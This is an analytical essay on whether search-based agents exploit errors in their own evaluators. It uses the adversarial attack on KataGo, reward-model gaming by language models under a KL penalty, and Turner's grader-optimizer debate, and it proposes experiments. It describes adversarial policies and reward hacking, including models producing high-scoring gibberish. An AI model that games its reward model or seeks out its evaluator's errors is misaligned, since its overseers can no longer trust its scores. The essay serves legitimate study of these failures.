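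| Who controls the moves | Adversary and victim alternate | Engine and opponent alternate, and the search imagines the opponent's moves | The agent chooses the whole plan |
| Is the evaluator frozen? | Yes, while the adversary trains against it | During a match, but not during self-play training | Yes in Turner's examples, though it could keep learning |
| Does it gain from the evaluator's mistake? | Yes, if the mistake costs the victim the game | No, it may lose the game | Yes, whenever the mistake raises the score |

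The same mistake helps the adversary and hurts the engine. If the adversary wins because KataGo wrongly judged a ring to be safe, the adversary's training reinforces the moves that led to the ring. If the same game were part of KataGo's training, it would instead lower the score KataGo gives to such positions.

A grader-optimizer also gains from evaluation mistakes, but not from the same ones as the adversary. Suppose KataGo estimates a 99 per cent chance of winning from one position, where it actually wins 80 per cent of its games, and a 60 per cent chance from another, where it actually wins 40 per cent. It overrates both by about the same amount. The adversary prefers the second position, where it wins 60 per cent of the time instead of 20. A grader-optimizer with KataGo's value head prefers the first because its score is higher. KataGo's search also prefers the first, correctly, because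 KataGo wins more often from there.

The adversary can learn which positions KataGo misjudges because it plays games to the end, where the rules determine the winner. KataGo's search relies mostly on estimates, so it can't distinguish an inflated score from an accurate one. It also has much less time to find errors. A search of 4,096 visits on each of 150 moves evaluates at most about 614,000 positions in a game, and KataGo carries nothing from it into the next game. The adversary was trained for 545 million steps. By FAR AI's own test of ability, one search is a far weaker attacker than the adversary, though a grader-optimizer could study its evaluator for any length of time.

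The best reason to apply the Go result to an agent's own planner is that a planner with no opponent controls every move. The adversary plays only half the moves and still gets KataGo to build a ring, so the result might understate how easily such a planner could reach positions its own evaluator misjudges. But the adversary seeks out KataGo's errors because they let it win, while a planner would have a reason to seek out its own only if the inflated score were higher than the scores of its other options.

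The adversary trained against a fixed engine. A search during a match also uses a fixed evaluator, but it has only that match to exploit it. Self-play corrects many of the errors that make the engine lose games. A grader-optimizer with a fixed evaluator gets no such correction, and its goal of scoring well on that evaluator gives it no reason to seek one.

The attack shows that a superhuman engine's evaluator makes large errors in positions that legal play can reach, which is part of what is needed to show that agents exploit their own evaluators. It doesn't show that the engine's own search favors moves that lead to those errors.

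### A separate system and a fixed reward model

The analogy holds best for a system trained separately, with a fixed model's scores as its reward. Like the Go adversary, such a system can practise at length against a model that doesn't change and profit from its mistakes. But the adversary's reward came from the rules of Go, not from KataGo's estimates. In a closer analogue, researchers would reward a program for raising a frozen value head's estimate over fifty moves, then use a stronger engine to evaluate the final position.

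For language models, FAR AI's evidence dates from 2023 or earlier. Reward models still gave high scores to gibberish, so developers had to add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If π<sub>0</sub> is the original model, π the trained one and *r*(*x*) the score for answer *x*, training with the penalty tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

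where *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This is ThermodynamicBot's formula with each option weighted by how likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose one in a billion of the original model's answers is gibberish that scores ten points more than the rest, which all score the same. The trained model produces the gibberish about once in 45,000 answers at β = 1, a third of the time at β = 0.5, and almost 99 per cent of the time at β = 0.4. The reward model is the same in each case, so whether the trained model exploits it depends on how strongly training favours high scores and how rarely the original model produces the gibberish. The answerer and the critic agreed on much the same point about the face classifier.

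FAR AI suggests other ways to limit the pressure on a helper. Developers could take several answers from a model that imitates people and keep the highest-scoring one. They could also correct the helper, return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and train it again. The helper would then only have to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly, and a large difference between the two versions of the main system might indicate that the first version had been exploiting the helper.

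Even a system that has learned to exploit its reward model need not be a grader-optimizer. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner is 95 per cent confident that any such scoring procedure will have exploitable errors. But he compares reward to a chisel that shapes an agent's habits, and those habits don't have to resemble the reward. A model that earned high scores for needlessly long answers may simply have a habit of writing them.

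Researchers could distinguish a model that only has a habit of writing long answers from a grader-optimizer by correcting the reward model and letting the trained model consult the corrected scores, without further training. The model with the habit would keep writing long answers, while the grader-optimizer would drop them and look for another error. Agents that game an outside scorer are therefore evidence about training against a scorer, not about how an agent treats its own values.

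### Comparing search-chosen lines with random ones

Experiments on the engine itself could measure whether its planner exploits its own evaluator, which the outside attacks leave open. The LessWrong debate was not about Go engines, so the results each side would expect are inferred from its arguments.

In one experiment, KataGo would analyse positions from ordinary games at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 visits. Researchers would follow the search's preferred line of play for ten moves and record the value head's score for the final position. They would do the same for lines drawn at random from the policy head's probabilities, since completely random moves would soon lead to positions unlike any in real games. An independent, stronger engine would then judge all the final positions. If *v̂* is KataGo's score and *v*<sub>J</sub> the judge's, both for the player whose turn it was at the start, the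 quantity to measure is

$$D(n) = \overline{(\hat v - v_J)}_{\text{search},\,n\text{ visits}} - \overline{(\hat v - v_J)}_{\text{random}}$$

where each bar is an average over lines. If the answerer is right, *D* should grow with the number of visits until the search is deep enough to see its mistakes. If the critic's account applies to Go, *D* should stay small or shrink.

An average could hide rare large errors, so the researchers would also have to count them. If one random line in 1,000 ends in a badly misjudged position and search doubles that rate, they would need roughly 23,500 random lines and as many from search for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The judge also must not share KataGo's blind spots, which rules out most strong engines for positions with rings.

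They should also score the final position rather than use the search's average for the first move. *Measurable Monte Carlo Search Error Bounds* (2021) found that tree search never overestimated values in its tests, because the averages included poor results from early exploration. The same effect could hide an inflated score in KataGo.

Nobody appears to have published this exact comparison. Grupen and colleagues could evaluate tic-tac-toe positions perfectly, but they sorted AlphaZero's errors by how often it had visited each position in training, not by whether its search would choose the position. Researchers could use the same kind of data to make the comparison for a small game.

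*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether the chess engine Leela gives a position about the same score before and after the move it recommends. Raising the search from 400 to 3,200 positions per move cut the number of large discrepancies by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If larger searches chose moves with more inflated scores, sharp drops after the move should have become more common. This is mild evidence for the critic's side, but both scores came from Leela, so the test would miss an error that persisted through both searches.

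### An opponent with a different evaluator

A small *D* in that experiment could mean that the search has little tendency to favour errors, or that the imagined opponent keeps the search away from them. To find out which, researchers could repeat the experiment with another engine choosing the opponent's moves, both inside KataGo's search and on the board. This engine should be about as strong as KataGo and judge rings correctly, but have no training against KataGo.

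Such an opponent might steer toward positions that KataGo overrates on its own, because it would rate them as good for itself. The researchers would therefore need a control, a version of KataGo with a corrected value head playing the same opponent. If the answerer is right, the uncorrected version should reach the overrated positions more often than the control, and the gap should widen as the uncorrected version searches more. The critic's account predicts that both versions will reach them about equally often, although the uncorrected one will lose more of the resulting games.

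Joshi's modified chess search is a partial version of this experiment. Its imagined opponent searched less but still used Leela's evaluator, so it doesn't show what happens when the opponent evaluates positions differently.

### A task with no opponent

The remaining experiment would remove the opponent by using a one-player task with an exact simulator and a fixed, learned value function. Having KataGo choose both sides' moves wouldn't work, because White could throw the game and Black's genuine wins would score as highly as its mistaken ones. Researchers would increase the search and record the planner's predicted and actual returns. The answerer's claim implies that the gap between them will widen, and that beyond some point the actual return may fall while the predicted return keeps rising. On the critic's account, the actual return should improve and then level off, as long as the policy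 seldom proposes plans that the value function overestimates.

An agent can select for errors in its own value estimates even when it looks only one step ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) fitted a separate value estimate for each of ten actions, using a few sampled points. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test with larger searches. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how each action changes the game. With more simulations, it kept improving at 9-by-9 Go and at Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. Its results stayed the same in the video game Pong, but fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of simulations.

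The answerer would expect this contrast, since only the board games have an opponent in the search. But MuZero's model of the video games was also much less accurate, especially more than five steps ahead, and Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated model errors may have caused the decline. They also reported only how well MuZero played, not whether its predictions of its own results were too high. Repeating the test with the real games in place of the learned model would remove model error, the main confound.

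*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an existing agent's value estimates for simulated robots with the average return its learned policy achieved over 100 attempts without the planner. The estimates were 15 per cent too high for a simple hopping robot, 231 per cent for a trotting dog, and 2,159 per cent for a running humanoid. Because the planner wasn't used, these figures don't show how far it was misled. The policy had learned to choose actions with high estimated values, so this case is closer to a system trained against a scorer, although here the scorer was learning too.

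Lin and colleagues attribute the lasting errors to the planner, which collects the training data but seldom visits the states that the policy would choose. The inflated values of those states therefore go uncorrected. Keeping the policy close to the planner's behaviour improved performance, especially for the humanoids.

A small map with two possible end states, one of them overrated, illustrates the problem. When the planner starts on the left, it can see a better route, so it never visits the overrated state and training never corrects that state's value. When it starts on the right, it goes to the overrated state because of the inflated value. The map is invented, but it shows how a planner can avoid an overrated state throughout training and still choose it later without an opponent leading it there.
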